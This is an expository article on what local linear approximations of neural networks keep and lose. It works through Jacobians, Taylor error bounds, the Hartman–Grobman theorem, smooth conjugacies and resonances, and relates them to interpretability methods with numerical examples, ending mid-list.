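# What local linear approximations of neural networks preserve and what they lose

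## What is a local linear approximation of a network?

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers into another. For example, it can turn the pixels of a photograph into a score for each possible label, or the words of a prompt, coded as numbers, into a score for each possible next word. The function is nonlinear, so doubling a change to the input may not double the change in the output, and the effect of two changes made together may not equal the sum of their separate effects. A local linear approximation is a linear function that approximates the network near one chosen point. Engineers have long used such approximations to analyze aircraft and electrical circuits. Researchers in interpretability, the field that studies what goes on inside trained networks, use them because a person can examine a linear function one contribution at a time, even when it has thousands of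 variables. The approximation's error usually grows with distance from the chosen point, and while it is sometimes harmless, it sometimes reverses the conclusion researchers would draw about the network.

### Layers, operating points and Jacobians

Designers build networks by composing layers. In the simplest kind, each layer takes the previous layer's output h, multiplies it by a matrix of weights W, adds a constant vector b, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ to every entry:

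hₖ = σ(Wₖ hₖ₋₁ + bₖ)

The entries of h are the network's activations. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, differ in that a layer adds to its input instead of replacing it. At each token position (a token is a word or a piece of one) a transformer carries a vector called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the update, leaving out normalisation steps, as

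hₖ = hₖ₋₁ + attention output + MLP output

where attention moves information between positions and the MLP, a small network of the simpler kind, acts on each position separately. The stream at any depth is therefore the original coding of the token plus the sum of everything the layers so far have added.

Linearising a network starts with choosing an operating point, the input or internal state around which the approximation should hold. The Jacobian is the matrix of first derivatives at that point. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which output i changes with input j. For the simple layer above, the Jacobian is DW, where D is a diagonal matrix holding the slope of σ at each unit's current input. By the chain rule, the Jacobian of the whole network is the product of the layers' Jacobians, in order. The weights are fixed, but the Jacobian changes with the operating point because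 the slopes in D do.

*From Black-Box to White-Box* (Moon, 2025) works this through for a network with one input, two hidden layers of two units each, and one output. At an input of 0.5, the derivatives of the hidden units with respect to the input are 0.740 and −0.238 in the first layer and 0.464 and 0.073 in the second. Raising the input by 0.01 should therefore raise the first unit in the first layer by about 0.0074 and lower the second unit in that layer by about 0.0024.

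The Jacobian of a transformer layer is the identity matrix plus the Jacobian of what the layer adds to the residual stream. The identity part is exact because copying the stream forward is already linear, so any error in linearising a single layer comes from the attention and MLP terms.

### The size of the error

The linearisation of a function f near x is its value there plus the Jacobian times the displacement d. Taylor's theorem adds a remainder r and a limit on its size:

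f(x + d) = f(x) + J d + r,  where ‖r‖ ≤ ½ L ‖d‖²

Here ‖d‖ is the length of the displacement and L is the largest curvature, the fastest rate at which the Jacobian changes along the displacement. *Compositional Curvature Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Entesari, Sharifi and Fazlyab, 2024) defines L as the smallest number such that the Jacobians at any two points differ by at most L times the distance between the points. The bound is proportional to the square of the length, so halving the displacement cuts the bound to a quarter.

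The formula can be applied to the first unit in Moon's example, which has a weight of 1 and a constant of 0. The unit uses Swish, a smooth function common in language models, defined as Swish(x) = x · s(x), where s(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) is a factor between 0 and 1. At the operating point 0.5, the unit's output is 0.311 and its slope is 0.740. The curvature of Swish never exceeds 0.5, so the bound on the error is d²/4.

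| Displacement from 0.5 | Predicted change | True change | Error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.1 | +0.0740 | +0.0762 | 0.0022 | 0.0025 |
| −3 | −2.22 | −0.50 | 1.72 | 2.25 |

For the small step, the prediction is off by about 3 per cent of the true change. For the large step, the prediction is more than four times the true change and puts the output at −1.91, although Swish never falls below about −0.28. The theorem holds in both rows, but in the second the error it allows is larger than the true change.

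The bound assumes a displacement in the worst possible direction. For a single output number, the leading error for the actual displacement d is ½ dᵀHd, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) splits the error in scores computed from a language model's output into this Hessian term and a remainder, and shows that the remainder shrinks with the cube of the displacement. The product of two numbers is a simple example, and a relevant one because networks multiply activations together in their gates and attention layers. At x = y = 1, the gradient of xy predicts that raising both by 0.1 adds 0.2. The true increase is 0.21, and the Hessian term accounts for the missing 0.01. Raising only one of them produces no error.

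Depth can raise the upper bound on a network's curvature, and with it the worst-case error of a linear approximation. Entesari and colleagues prove that when a function f follows a function g, the curvature of the combination is at most (curvature of g) × (steepest slope of f) + (curvature of f) × (steepest slope of g)². Swish has a steepest slope of about 1.1, so a chain of Swish units with weight 1 has a curvature of at most 0.5 for one unit, 1.15 for two and 2.0 for three. The bound grows faster with larger weights, though a trained network's curvature may stay far below it. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (2026) reports direct measurements of the approximation error for 46 randomly selected Jacobians of transformer layers, with displacements of up to half the length of a given activation vector. The error was consistently around 5 per cent for displacements below a tenth of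 that length.

Some networks use functions with a kink, such as ReLU, which copies positive inputs, turns negative ones into zero, and has no second derivative at zero. A network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs is exactly linear until the displacement moves some unit's input across zero. Past that point, the bound above no longer applies.

### One pass and repeated updates

The networks discussed so far run once, from input to output. Moon describes the linear model of such a network as a static map with no internal recurrence. A recurrent network applies the same update F repeatedly, feeding each state back in to obtain the next. A small error in one step can grow or die out over many steps, and it is natural to study where the states end up. Transformers share features of both kinds of network. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) treats depth as a form of discrete time,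 but each step has its own function, and the steps end at the last layer.

A fixed point of a repeated update is a state that the update leaves unchanged. For example, the update x → x/2 + 1 has a fixed point at x = 2. An eigenvalue of a square matrix J is a number λ for which some nonzero vector v satisfies Jv = λv. A matrix that halves the first coordinate and triples the second has the eigenvalues 0.5 and 3. When J is the Jacobian of an update at a fixed point, nearby states approach the fixed point along directions whose eigenvalues have magnitude less than 1 and move away along directions whose eigenvalues have magnitude greater than 1.

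Comparing two systems requires a way to translate the states of one into those of the other. A homeomorphism is a continuous change of coordinates with a continuous inverse, such as x → x³ on the line. It may stretch distances without limit: the inverse, the cube root, is infinitely steep at zero. A diffeomorphism is differentiable in both directions, which rules out the cube but admits x → 2x, or the logarithm as a map from the positive numbers to the whole line. Two updates F and G are topologically conjugate if some homeomorphism h satisfies

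h(F(x)) = G(h(x))

for every x, so that updating and then translating gives the same result as translating and then updating.

The systems F(x) = x/2 and G(x) = x/3 are conjugate. The translation from F to G, given in a set of University of Utah teaching notes, *preREU day4 notes*, raises the absolute value of x to the power ln 3/ln 2, about 1.585, and keeps the sign of x. Since 2 to that power is 3, halving x divides the translated value by three. Repeated updates bring every state toward zero in both systems. *Dynamic Programming* (2024) states more generally that a sequence of updates converges to a fixed point in one system exactly when its translation converges to the corresponding point in the other. But the speeds can differ: after ten steps from x = 1, F is at about 0.001 and G is at about 0.00002. According to the Utah notes, any two contractions of the line with positive slope are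 conjugate in this sense, so topological conjugacy alone doesn't tell us how fast such a system converges.

If the conjugacy h is a diffeomorphism, the rates must agree. *Differentiable conjugacies for one-dimensional maps* (Glendinning and Simpson, 2023) shows this by differentiating the conjugacy equation at a fixed point p, which gives h′(p)F′(p) = G′(h(p))h′(p). Since h′(p) is not zero, it cancels, leaving F′(p) = G′(h(p)). The slopes 1/2 and 1/3 differ, so no diffeomorphism can link the two updates.

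### Four things called linear

Interpretability papers use the word "linear" for at least four objects, which differ even for the Swish unit at the operating point 0.5.

The Jacobian defined above is taken at one point, and for this unit it is the slope 0.740. Researchers use it to predict the effect of a small change to an input or activation. For example, attribution patching estimates the effects of many internal interventions from one gradient calculation.

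A frozen linear map holds a network's nonlinear factors at the values they take for one input. For example, Swish multiplies its input x by the sigmoid s(x), which is 0.622 at x = 0.5. Holding the factor there gives the map x → 0.622x, which returns the unit's output of 0.311 exactly. Multiplying the input by the Jacobian instead gives 0.370. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) applies the same method to whole language models by freezing gates, attention weights and normalisation factors. The resulting map reproduces the model's output vector to about one part in a million at that input, but not at nearby inputs. It can be used to write a single prediction as a sum of contributions from the input tokens.

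An averaged Jacobian is the mean of the Jacobians at many operating points. For Swish at the inputs −2, 0.5 and 2, the slopes are −0.09, 0.74 and 1.09. Their mean is 0.58, which matches none of the three and has the opposite sign to the first. *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (Ostrow, Qian and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about large models, whose average Jacobian need not behave like any of the matrices averaged. The best-known averaged Jacobian is the Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), averaging over token positions and a thousand prompts. They use it to list the words that an internal state makes a model more likely to produce, now or later in the text.

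A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression trained to read a property, such as a word's grammatical category, from a network's activations. Researchers use it to find out whether information about that property is present at a given layer. They fit its coefficients to chosen examples and labels, without using the network's derivatives, such as the Swish unit's slope. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (2026) makes a related distinction between the Jacobian lens, which comes from the model's own linearisation, and earlier readout methods that fit maps to a decoding objective.

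### What would count as success

Whether a linear description is good depends on what it is for, and the standards differ for repeated dynamics and for a single pass.

For repeated dynamics, qualitative success means that the linear map has the same pattern of attracting and repelling directions as the network near the fixed point. The precise version of this condition is topological conjugacy, which the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees for a smooth, invertible update near a hyperbolic fixed point, one where no eigenvalue has absolute value 1. Quantitative success is measured by how far from the fixed point, and for how many steps, the predicted states stay within a stated distance of the true ones. Agreement between the eigenvalues at the fixed point is not evidence of quantitative success, because the linearisation shares the network's eigenvalues there by construction. A differentiable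 conjugacy helps because, close to the fixed point, it distorts distances only by bounded factors.

A single pass has no trajectories to compare, so qualitative success means correctly predicting whether each component pushes the output up or down and how the components rank in importance. Quantitative success means a small error relative to the true effect, which is found by making the change and running the network again. This procedure is called activation patching when the change replaces an internal activation with its value from another run. Zhang and Wang measure both kinds of success against activation patching. For ranking, they use rank correlation and the overlap between the predicted and true top five components. For size, they use the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects.

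A linear approximation can get the direction of a change right but its size wrong. For example, a Swish unit has a slope of 0.072 at the operating point −1. If the input decreases by 0.1, the approximation predicts that the output will fall by 0.0072. It actually falls by 0.0058, so the prediction has the right sign but is about a quarter too large. If the input decreases by 1.5, the approximation predicts a fall of 0.108, but the output rises by 0.079, so even the sign is wrong. Across many components, an approximation can rank the effects correctly but get their sizes wrong, or get the sizes nearly right but the ranking wrong. An estimate that doubles every effect ranks them perfectly, while errors of 2 per cent can swap two components whose effects are nearly equal.

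Neither standard means much unless the displacement is stated, because a smooth function meets both standards for a small enough change wherever its derivative is not zero. In activation patching, the researcher cannot simply choose a small displacement, since it is set by the difference between the two runs.

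## What does linearisation guarantee near a fixed point?

Taylor's bound covers a single application of a function, but a recurrent network applies its update many times. Near most fixed points, the network's trajectories have the same pattern as those of its linearisation for as long as the states stay close to the fixed point. David Grobman and Philip Hartman proved this independently around 1960. Their theorem does not guarantee that the linearisation preserves the trajectories' speeds or the distances between them.

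### The Hartman–Grobman theorem

Take an update F with a fixed point at 0, and let A be its Jacobian there. Hyperbolicity, the condition that no eigenvalue of A has magnitude 1, means that every direction either shrinks or grows under A. Tang (2026), in *Hölder Regularity of Hartman-Grobman Theorem on Vector Bundle*, gives the theorem in its usual form. If F is continuously differentiable near a hyperbolic fixed point, with a continuously differentiable inverse, then some homeomorphism h satisfies

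h(F(x)) = A h(x)

for all x close enough to 0. Applying the equation repeatedly shows that n steps of the network correspond to n steps of the linear map, provided the states stay within the region where h works.

A version of the theorem covers flows, which are systems that change continuously in time. A flow follows an equation x′ = X(x), where x′ is the rate of change of the state x, and its fixed points are the states where X is zero. Over a time t, the linearised flow multiplies a direction with eigenvalue λ by e^(λt). That factor has size 1 only if λ has zero real part, so a fixed point is hyperbolic when no eigenvalue has zero real part. *Linearization via the Lie Derivative* (Chicone and Swanson, 2000) proves that, near a hyperbolic fixed point, the flow is conjugate to its linearisation by a map that matches their states at equal times.

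The theorem matches the true trajectory from x with the linear trajectory from h(x). Researchers who test a linearisation usually start both systems from the same x, a comparison the theorem does not cover. In Chicone and Swanson's example x′ = −ax + x², with a = 1, the change of coordinates simplifies to h(x) = x/(1 − x), which sends 0.5 to 1. A true trajectory that starts at 0.5 therefore ends up twice as far from zero as the linear prediction from 0.5, although both shrink at the same rate. From 0.9 the factor is 10, and from 0.01 it is 1.01.

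### A single tanh unit

The simplest recurrent network has one unit, no input, and the update x → tanh(wx). It has a fixed point at 0, and because tanh has slope 1 there, the Jacobian is w.

| w | Start | Steps | True state | Linear prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 0.028 | 0.031 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.158 | 0.160 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 10 | 0.956 | 10.24 |
| 1 | 1 | 100 | 0.12 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 10,000 | 0.012 | 1 |
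| 0.99 | 1 | 100 | 0.07 | 0.37 |

At w = 0.5 the fixed point is stable, and the linearisation works well even when the state starts as far away as 1. The true state falls slightly faster than the prediction at first, and then the ratio of the true state to the prediction settles at 0.903. This ratio is h(1), where h(x) is the limit, as n grows, of the true state after n steps from x divided by 0.5ⁿ. The function h satisfies the conjugacy equation.

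At w = 2 the fixed point at 0 repels nearby states. The linearisation is accurate to about 1 per cent for the first four steps. After that, tanh flattens out and the true state settles at a second fixed point near 0.96, while the linear prediction grows without bound. This does not contradict the theorem, because the state has left the region where h applies. The Jacobian at the second fixed point is about 0.17, so a linearisation there correctly predicts the rapid convergence, but it does not predict the earlier growth away from 0.

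At w = 1 the theorem does not apply, since the only eigenvalue is 1. The linearisation is x → x, so its prediction stays constant, while the true state slowly decays. Near zero, tanh x is about x − x³/3, so 1/x² rises by about 2/3 at each step. After t steps the state is therefore close to the square root of 3/(2t), whatever its starting value. The inverse function, artanh, also has slope 1 at zero, but applying it repeatedly moves states away from zero. The Jacobian cannot distinguish these cases, because higher-order terms determine the behaviour along a neutral direction. Some recurrent networks use such a direction to store a quantity as a position along a line of fixed points, known as a line attractor.

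Hyperbolicity is a yes-or-no condition, but the error changes gradually. At w = 0.99 the fixed point is hyperbolic and the theorem holds, but after 100 steps starting from 1, the linear prediction is more than five times too large. This is because the cubic term causes most of the decay until the state is quite close to zero.

### Why the proof gives only a homeomorphism

Chicone and Swanson's proof first splits the flow into its linear part and a nonlinear remainder. They multiply the remainder by a smooth function that equals 1 near the fixed point and 0 beyond some radius r. This leaves the system unchanged close to the fixed point and makes the remainder small everywhere else. They then look for a change of coordinates of the form x + η(x), where η is bounded.

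We can rewrite the conjugacy equation as a formula that turns one candidate for η into another. The formula sums the remainder along linear trajectories, backward in time for the contracting directions and forward for the expanding ones, so that the exponential factors shrink and the sum stays finite. The proof needs hyperbolicity because these factors would not shrink in a neutral direction. For small r, applying the formula to any two candidates at least halves the largest gap between their values, so repeated application converges to a single η. The resulting map is one-to-one. If it sent two points to the same place, the difference between their linear trajectories would stay bounded both forward and backward in time, which is possible in a hyperbolic system only if the difference is zero.

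The argument controls the values of η but not its slopes. Smooth functions can converge in value to a function with a kink, as the square root of x² + 1/n converges to |x|. Chicone and Swanson show that this happens for the flow x′ = −ax + x². The η from their proof must have a positive slope just to the right of zero and a negative slope just to the left, so it has no derivative at the fixed point. The kink comes from the method, since the smooth change of coordinates given earlier linearises the same flow. For some other systems, no smooth change of coordinates can linearise the flow.

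The region given by the proof can also be much smaller than the one where the conjugacy holds. For x′ = −ax + x², the proof establishes the conjugacy only at distances below a/40 from the fixed point, while the explicit formula is valid up to a distance of a.

Zgliczyński (2018), in *Topological shadowing and the Grobman-Hartman Theorem*, constructs h for updates more geometrically. After a similar modification far from the fixed point, each linear trajectory has exactly one true trajectory that stays within a fixed distance of it at every past and future step, and h matches the two. That distance can be anything above the larger of 2M/(c_u − 1) and 2M/(1 − c_s), where M bounds the size of the nonlinear remainder, c_u is the weakest expansion per step, and c_s is the contraction factor closest to 1. With c_u = 2 and c_s = 0.5, the matched trajectories stay within about 4M of each other. If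 c_s is 0.99, the bound rises to 200M.

### Speeds and oscillations that a homeomorphism can hide

Topologically conjugate maps can converge at different rates, as in the earlier example of halving and dividing by three. Halving and dividing by four are also conjugate, through h(x) = sign(x)x², because halving x divides x² by four.

Berger and Wynne (2018) prove in *On the classification of finite-dimensional linear flows* that two hyperbolic linear flows are topologically equivalent exactly when they have the same numbers of contracting and expanding dimensions. In the plane this gives three classes: everything approaches the fixed point, everything leaves it, or one direction approaches and another leaves (a saddle). In 100 dimensions there are only 101 classes, however much the eigenvalues vary. If the equivalence must also be continuously differentiable, the two matrices must agree up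 to a change of basis and a single rescaling of time, so the ratios between eigenvalues have to match. For updates, the topological class also depends on whether the map reverses orientation. For example, x → −x/2 jumps from one side of zero to the other at every step, and no homeomorphism can turn it into x → x/2.

Oscillation is lost as well. A flow in the plane that moves every state toward the origin at exponential rate 1 while turning it at 5 radians per unit of time has eigenvalues −1 ± 5i and spiral trajectories. A flow with both eigenvalues equal to −1 moves every state straight in, a pattern called a node. Rotating each point at distance r from the origin by the angle 5 log r translates the spiral into the node, because log r falls at rate 1 along a trajectory and the rotation cancels the turning. The translation is continuous at the origin because rotation leaves distances from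 the origin unchanged. It also preserves the rate of approach, but it turns a damped oscillation into motion along a straight line.

Mathematicians looked for smoother changes of coordinates partly to avoid these losses. According to *Smooth Linearization of Nonautonomous Differential Equations with a Nonuniform Dichotomy*, the properties they wanted to preserve include the direction from which a trajectory approaches the fixed point and the rate at which it converges.

 

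That 2019 paper traces the effort back to Shlomo Sternberg's work in the 1950s.

### A system with a resonance

The following flow in the plane has a stable fixed point and a single nonlinear term:

x′ = −2x + y²,  y′ = −y

Its solution is y = y₀e^(−t) and x = e^(−2t)(x₀ + y₀²t), where x₀ and y₀ are the starting values. The linearisation drops the y² term and gives x = e^(−2t)x₀. Starting from x₀ = 0.01 and y₀ = 0.1, the true x is 1 + t times the linear prediction, or 11 times at t = 10. Starting closer to the fixed point delays the growth of this relative error but does not prevent it.

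The factor t appears because the nonlinear term y² shrinks at rate 2, the same rate at which x shrinks by itself. This match is called a resonance, which occurs when one eigenvalue equals a sum of two or more eigenvalues, with repeats allowed. Here, −2 = (−1) + (−1). For updates, the sum is replaced by a product, so 0.25 = 0.5 × 0.5 is a resonance.

The change of coordinates u = x + y² log|y|, with u = x when y = 0, linearises the flow, because differentiating gives u′ = −2u. The first derivative of y² log|y| is 2y log|y| + y, which goes to zero with y, but the second derivative contains log|y| and is unbounded near y = 0. The change of coordinates is therefore once but not twice differentiable. Chicone and Swanson, who use the same system with the names of x and y exchanged, report Sternberg's proof that no twice-differentiable change of coordinates linearises it. The formula also sends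 the starting point (0.01, 0.1) to about (−0.013, 0.1). From this point, x stays positive at all later times in the original system, while u stays negative in the linear one, so a conjugacy need not preserve the sign of a coordinate.

Changing the coefficient of x removes the resonance, but it does not always improve the linear prediction of x. The table uses the same starting point.

| Coefficient of x | Linearising coordinate | True x ÷ linear x at t = 10 | Ratio at later times |
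|---|---|---|---|
| −1.5 | x + 2y² | 3.0 | stays near 3 |
| −2 | x + y² log\|y\| | 11 | 1 + t |
| −2.1 | x − 10y² | 18 | 10e^(0.1t) − 9 |

In the last row, the change of coordinates is a smooth polynomial, but the prediction for x is the worst of the three. The linear prediction for x decays at rate 2.1, while the y² term in the true x decays at only rate 2 and eventually accounts for nearly all of it. A smooth conjugacy therefore does not guarantee an accurate prediction for each coordinate. Fast-decaying coordinates are especially prone to this error because products of slower ones can outlast them.

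### How smooth the change of coordinates can be

For any system the theorem covers, one can choose a Hölder continuous h, meaning that h sends two nearby points a distance d apart to points at most C·d^α apart, for some constant C and an exponent α between 0 and 1. Zgliczyński recovers the best known general estimate of α from the eigenvalues. For the contracting directions, α can be anything below the logarithm of the magnitude closest to 1 divided by the logarithm of the smallest magnitude. The expanding directions give a similar ratio, and the smaller of the two limits applies. If the contracting eigenvalues range from 0.5 to 0.9 and there are no expanding ones, the limit is about 0.15. With C = 1, two states a millionth apart could land about 0.12 apart. If all the eigenvalues have the same magnitude, the limit is 1, and the corresponding distance is close to a millionth.

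An exponent of exactly 1 would make h Lipschitz, meaning that it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Zhang, Lu and Zhang (2017), in *Differentiability of the conjugacy in the Hartman-Grobman Theorem*, note that h is in general not Lipschitz, however smooth the original system is. Hartman's three-dimensional counterexample shows how this can happen. Newhouse (2017), in *On a Differentiable Linearization Theorem of Philip Hartman*, gives it as the update

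(x, y, z) → (ax, b(y + εxz), cz)

with a > b > 1 > c > 0, ε not zero, and b = ac. Take a = 4, b = 2 and c = 0.5. The product xz then doubles at each step, exactly as y does by itself, and after n steps y has become 2ⁿ(y₀ + nεx₀z₀). The linearisation misses the term with n. Replacing y by y − εxz log₄|x| absorbs it, because log₄|x| rises by one at each step. But the slope of this correction in the x direction contains z log|x|, which is unbounded as x approaches zero with z held fixed. Hartman proved that no other choice gives a continuously differentiable h with a continuously differentiable inverse. The failure depends on exact equality: when b differs from ac, Newhouse gives a polynomial change of coordinates that linearises the update. Its coefficient is bε/(b − ac), so it becomes very large near the resonance. With c = 0.49 it is already 50ε.

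For this example, the general Hölder estimate guarantees exponents only up to 0.5, but *α-Hölder linearization* (Rayskin, 1997) proves that every exponent below 1 is possible.

Hartman also proved that h can be continuously differentiable for any hyperbolic fixed point in the plane, and in any number of dimensions when all directions contract or all expand. Chicone and Swanson prove both results again for flows with continuous second derivatives. The remaining cases are saddles in three or more dimensions, and Newhouse's results cover many of them. For a smooth update, his condition uses the ratio of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue magnitude among the expanding directions, and the same ratio among the contracting ones. Both ratios must be smaller than the weakest factor by which any direction expands or contracts per step. In Hartman's example, the expanding eigenvalues are 4 and 2,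 so the condition just fails because their ratio of 2 equals the weakest factor.

Saddles matter because trajectories can pass close to one, travel far away and come back. Newhouse points out that studying such trajectories often requires estimates of derivatives, so the topological theorem is inadequate.

Higher smoothness generally requires the absence of resonances. Sternberg showed that an infinitely differentiable system with a hyperbolic fixed point has an infinitely differentiable linearising change of coordinates if its eigenvalues satisfy no resonance relation. *Smooth Linearization of Nonautonomous Difference Equations with a Nonuniform Dichotomy* (2017) recounts that Poincaré had earlier proved a version for analytic updates, those given locally by power series, when the eigenvalues all lie inside the unit circle or all lie outside it. Exact resonances are rare among arbitrary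 numbers, but near misses are easy to find in large systems. With 100 eigenvalues there are 5,050 pairs, counting repeats, and the product of each pair could equal any of the 100, which gives 505,000 possible relations before considering combinations of three or more.

The system must also be smooth enough. Newhouse describes an update on the line, due to Sternberg, that multiplies x by a(1 − 1/log|x|), with a between 0 and 1. It is continuously differentiable with slope a at zero, but has no continuously differentiable linearisation. For a = 1/2, the ratio of the true state to the linear prediction after n steps grows roughly as n^1.44. *On the failure of linearization for germs of $C^1$ hyperbolic vector fields* (2022) constructs similar flows on the line, for which every conjugacy to the linear flow stretches or shrinks some distances by arbitrarily large factors.

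### What the Jacobian determines at the fixed point

Despite these counterexamples, the eigenvalues of a Jacobian indicate more than which directions attract and which repel. A change of coordinates h can have a derivative at the fixed point even if it is rough at nearby points, and in 2003 Guysinsky, Hasselblatt and Rayskin proved that such an h always exists for infinitely differentiable updates. *Invertible Contractions and ODE's That Are Not C1-Linearizable* adds that the derivative of h at the fixed point can be the identity, and that the result fails in infinitely many dimensions. This limitation does not affect a network with finitely many units.

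Belitskii and Rayskin (2018), in *On a conjecture of the paper Differentiability of the Conjugacy*, recount that an earlier attempt to prove this result contained an error, and that the 2003 proof needed many derivatives. Zhang and colleagues later showed that a first derivative is enough if it is Hölder continuous at the fixed point, with an exponent that depends on the eigenvalues. They also gave a counterexample showing that a continuous first derivative alone is not enough. Networks built from tanh or Swish units meet the smoothness requirement because they are infinitely differentiable, but the fixed point must still be hyperbolic and the network's update must be invertible near it.

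Belitskii and Rayskin state the conclusion as an estimate:

h(x) = x + O(‖x‖^(1+β))

for some β above zero. The last term is at most a constant times that power of the distance from the fixed point. If β is 0.5 and the constant is 1, h moves a state at distance 0.01 by at most 10 per cent of that distance, and a state at distance 0.0001 by at most 1 per cent. Hartman's counterexample fits this pattern despite its unbounded slopes. With ε = 1, the correction at x = z = 0.01 and y = 0 is about 2 per cent of the distance from the origin. At x = z = 0.0001 it is about 0.05 per cent.

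The estimate shows that the Jacobian's rates describe how fast true trajectories converge, which the topological theorem cannot show. As a true trajectory approaches the fixed point, the ratio between its distance from that point and that of its matched linear trajectory tends to 1, so the two converge at the same exponential rate. The angle between them tends to zero, so if the linear trajectory spirals, the true one does too. The earlier conjugacies, which did not preserve these properties, do not have the identity as their derivative at the origin. At that point, sign(x)x² has slope zero and the rotation by 5 log r has no derivative. These conjugacies linked two different linear systems, whereas the 2003 result links a system to its own linearisation.

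The states that converge to a hyperbolic fixed point form a smooth surface tangent to the contracting directions of the Jacobian, and the states that converge to it backward in time form another, tangent to the expanding directions. The lecture notes *Stable Manifold Theorem* (1999) explain that smooth changes of variable can match important structures like these even when the full conjugacy cannot be smooth, as in Hartman's counterexample.

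These guarantees apply in the limit and to the state as a whole. In the resonant flow, the linear prediction for x was too small by a factor of 11 at t = 10. But y was then about 0.0000045, roughly 20,000 times larger than x, so the error was only about 0.005 per cent of the state's distance from the fixed point. An error of that size is negligible when estimating how fast the network settles, but it matters to a researcher who reads a variable from x alone.

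## Does that guarantee cover a feedforward network or a transformer?

The Hartman–Grobman theorem does not apply directly to a single forward pass, because it concerns one update applied repeatedly near a fixed point, a state that the update leaves unchanged. An image classifier may turn 150,528 pixel values into 1,000 scores, so its output cannot be fed back in as input, and it has no fixed points. In a transformer, each layer's output is the same size as its input, but the layers have different weights, so a state that one layer leaves unchanged will usually be changed by the next. The pass also ends at the last layer, so there is no long-run behavior for the theorem to describe.

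Two other theorems do cover a single pass through the network, and their changes of coordinates are smoother than those of Hartman–Grobman. But they preserve less, because the change of coordinates at the input can be unrelated to the one at the output.

### The inverse function and constant rank theorems

Suppose a network f has as many outputs as inputs and an invertible Jacobian J at x. Then, by the inverse function theorem, f is one-to-one near x, with a differentiable inverse whose Jacobian at f(x) is J⁻¹.

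The curvature L from Taylor's bound gives a minimum size for this region. Let s be the smallest factor by which J stretches any direction. Within a distance r of x, the Jacobian changes by at most Lr, so two inputs a distance e apart have outputs at least (s − Lr)e apart. The network is therefore one-to-one within a distance s/L of x. For the Swish unit at 0.5, s is 0.740 and L is 0.5, so the guarantee reaches 1.48 to either side, down to −0.98. The unit is actually one-to-one down to −1.28, where Swish has its minimum.

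The constant rank theorem also covers networks that lose information. The rank of a matrix is the number of independent directions in its output. If the Jacobian has the same rank k at every point near x, there are diffeomorphisms φ of the input and ψ of the output such that

ψ(f(φ⁻¹(u₁, …, uₙ))) = (u₁, …, u_k, 0, …, 0)

In the new coordinates, the network copies k input coordinates and discards the rest. For example, f(x, y) = (x + y, (x + y)²) has rank 1 everywhere. If we use u = x + y and v = y as input coordinates and replace the outputs (p, q) with (p, q − p²), f becomes (u, v) → (u, 0).

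A smooth network meets the theorem's condition near almost any operating point, because arbitrarily close to every input there are points around which the Jacobian's rank is constant. *Do unlearning algorithms learn the right features?* (2026) uses the theorem to show that when a network with d outputs has a Jacobian of rank d, small changes to the input can move the output in every direction.

Transformers contain both layers with invertible Jacobians and layers without them. A common normalisation step rescales a vector of n numbers to a fixed length. If we ignore the tiny constant that prevents division by zero, its Jacobian has rank n − 1, because lengthening the input does not change the output. A layer that adds to the residual stream has the Jacobian I + B, where B is the Jacobian of what it adds. If B shortens every nonzero vector, I + B cannot send a nonzero vector to zero, so it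 is invertible. *Transforming Rank* (2026) recounts a 2022 proof that the rank of the Jacobian from the input cannot increase with depth, and notes that a residual block does not reduce the rank if the part it adds is small.

### What separate changes of coordinates erase

The map (x, y) → (100x, 0.01y) is 10,000 times more sensitive to its first input than to its second. In the input coordinates u = 100x and v = 0.01y, it becomes the identity, which is equally sensitive to both inputs. A change of coordinates can also remove a minus sign, since x → −x becomes the identity in the coordinate u = −x. The equivalence therefore doesn't preserve the signs of effects or their ranking by size.

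A differentiable conjugacy preserves the slope at a fixed point because the same map h appears on both sides of the equation, so its slope cancels. When the input and output have separate maps, their slopes need not cancel, and a suitable choice of maps can turn any invertible Jacobian into any other invertible Jacobian of the same dimensions.

Only the rank is preserved. *Implicit Bias of Large Depth Networks* (2022) considers functions made of a linear map A between two invertible changes of coordinates. The Jacobian of such a function has the same rank as A, and this rank is the smallest number of intermediate variables through which the function can be computed. But the exact rank carries little information, because almost every matrix has full rank. *Learning to Compress* (2024) therefore counts only the singular values (the factors by which a matrix stretches its principal directions)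 above a threshold. With a threshold of 0.1, the map (x, y) → (100x, 0.01y) has rank 1 and the identity has rank 2, although the two differ only in the units of their outputs. The rank that researchers measure in practice therefore depends on the units, and the theorem does not guarantee that it is preserved.

In the network's original units, Taylor's bound gives a more useful guarantee. For a single output, the linearisation predicts the sign of a change correctly whenever the predicted change is larger than ½L‖d‖², where d is the step and L is the Lipschitz constant of the gradient. At the operating point −1, where Swish has slope 0.072, the guarantee covers any step shorter than 0.29. If the input decreases, the predicted sign in fact stays correct for steps up to about 0.60.

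### Where the rank drops

The function x² has slope 0 at x = 0, so its derivative has rank 0 there and rank 1 everywhere else. The linearisation at 0 is constant, so it predicts that moving x has no effect, but the output rises whichever way x moves. No change of coordinates can fix this, because a constant function stays constant in any coordinates.

The failure also affects nearby operating points. At x = 0.01 the slope is 0.02, so the linearisation predicts that a step of −0.1 will lower the output by 0.002, but the output rises by 0.008. The constant rank theorem holds at 0.01, but only in a region that excludes zero.

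At a point where the gradient is zero, the Hessian usually determines the function's qualitative shape nearby. If the Hessian is invertible, a smooth change of input coordinates near that point turns the function into a constant plus a sum of squares, each with a plus or minus sign. For example, x² + y² and x² − y² both have zero gradient at the origin, but the first has a minimum there and the second a saddle.

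Kuehn and Kuntz (2024), in *Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs*, worked out which networks with a single output can have such points. Their results concern networks of simple layers with smooth activation functions that always increase, such as tanh, and weight matrices of full rank:

- If the layers never widen from input to output, the gradient is never zero.
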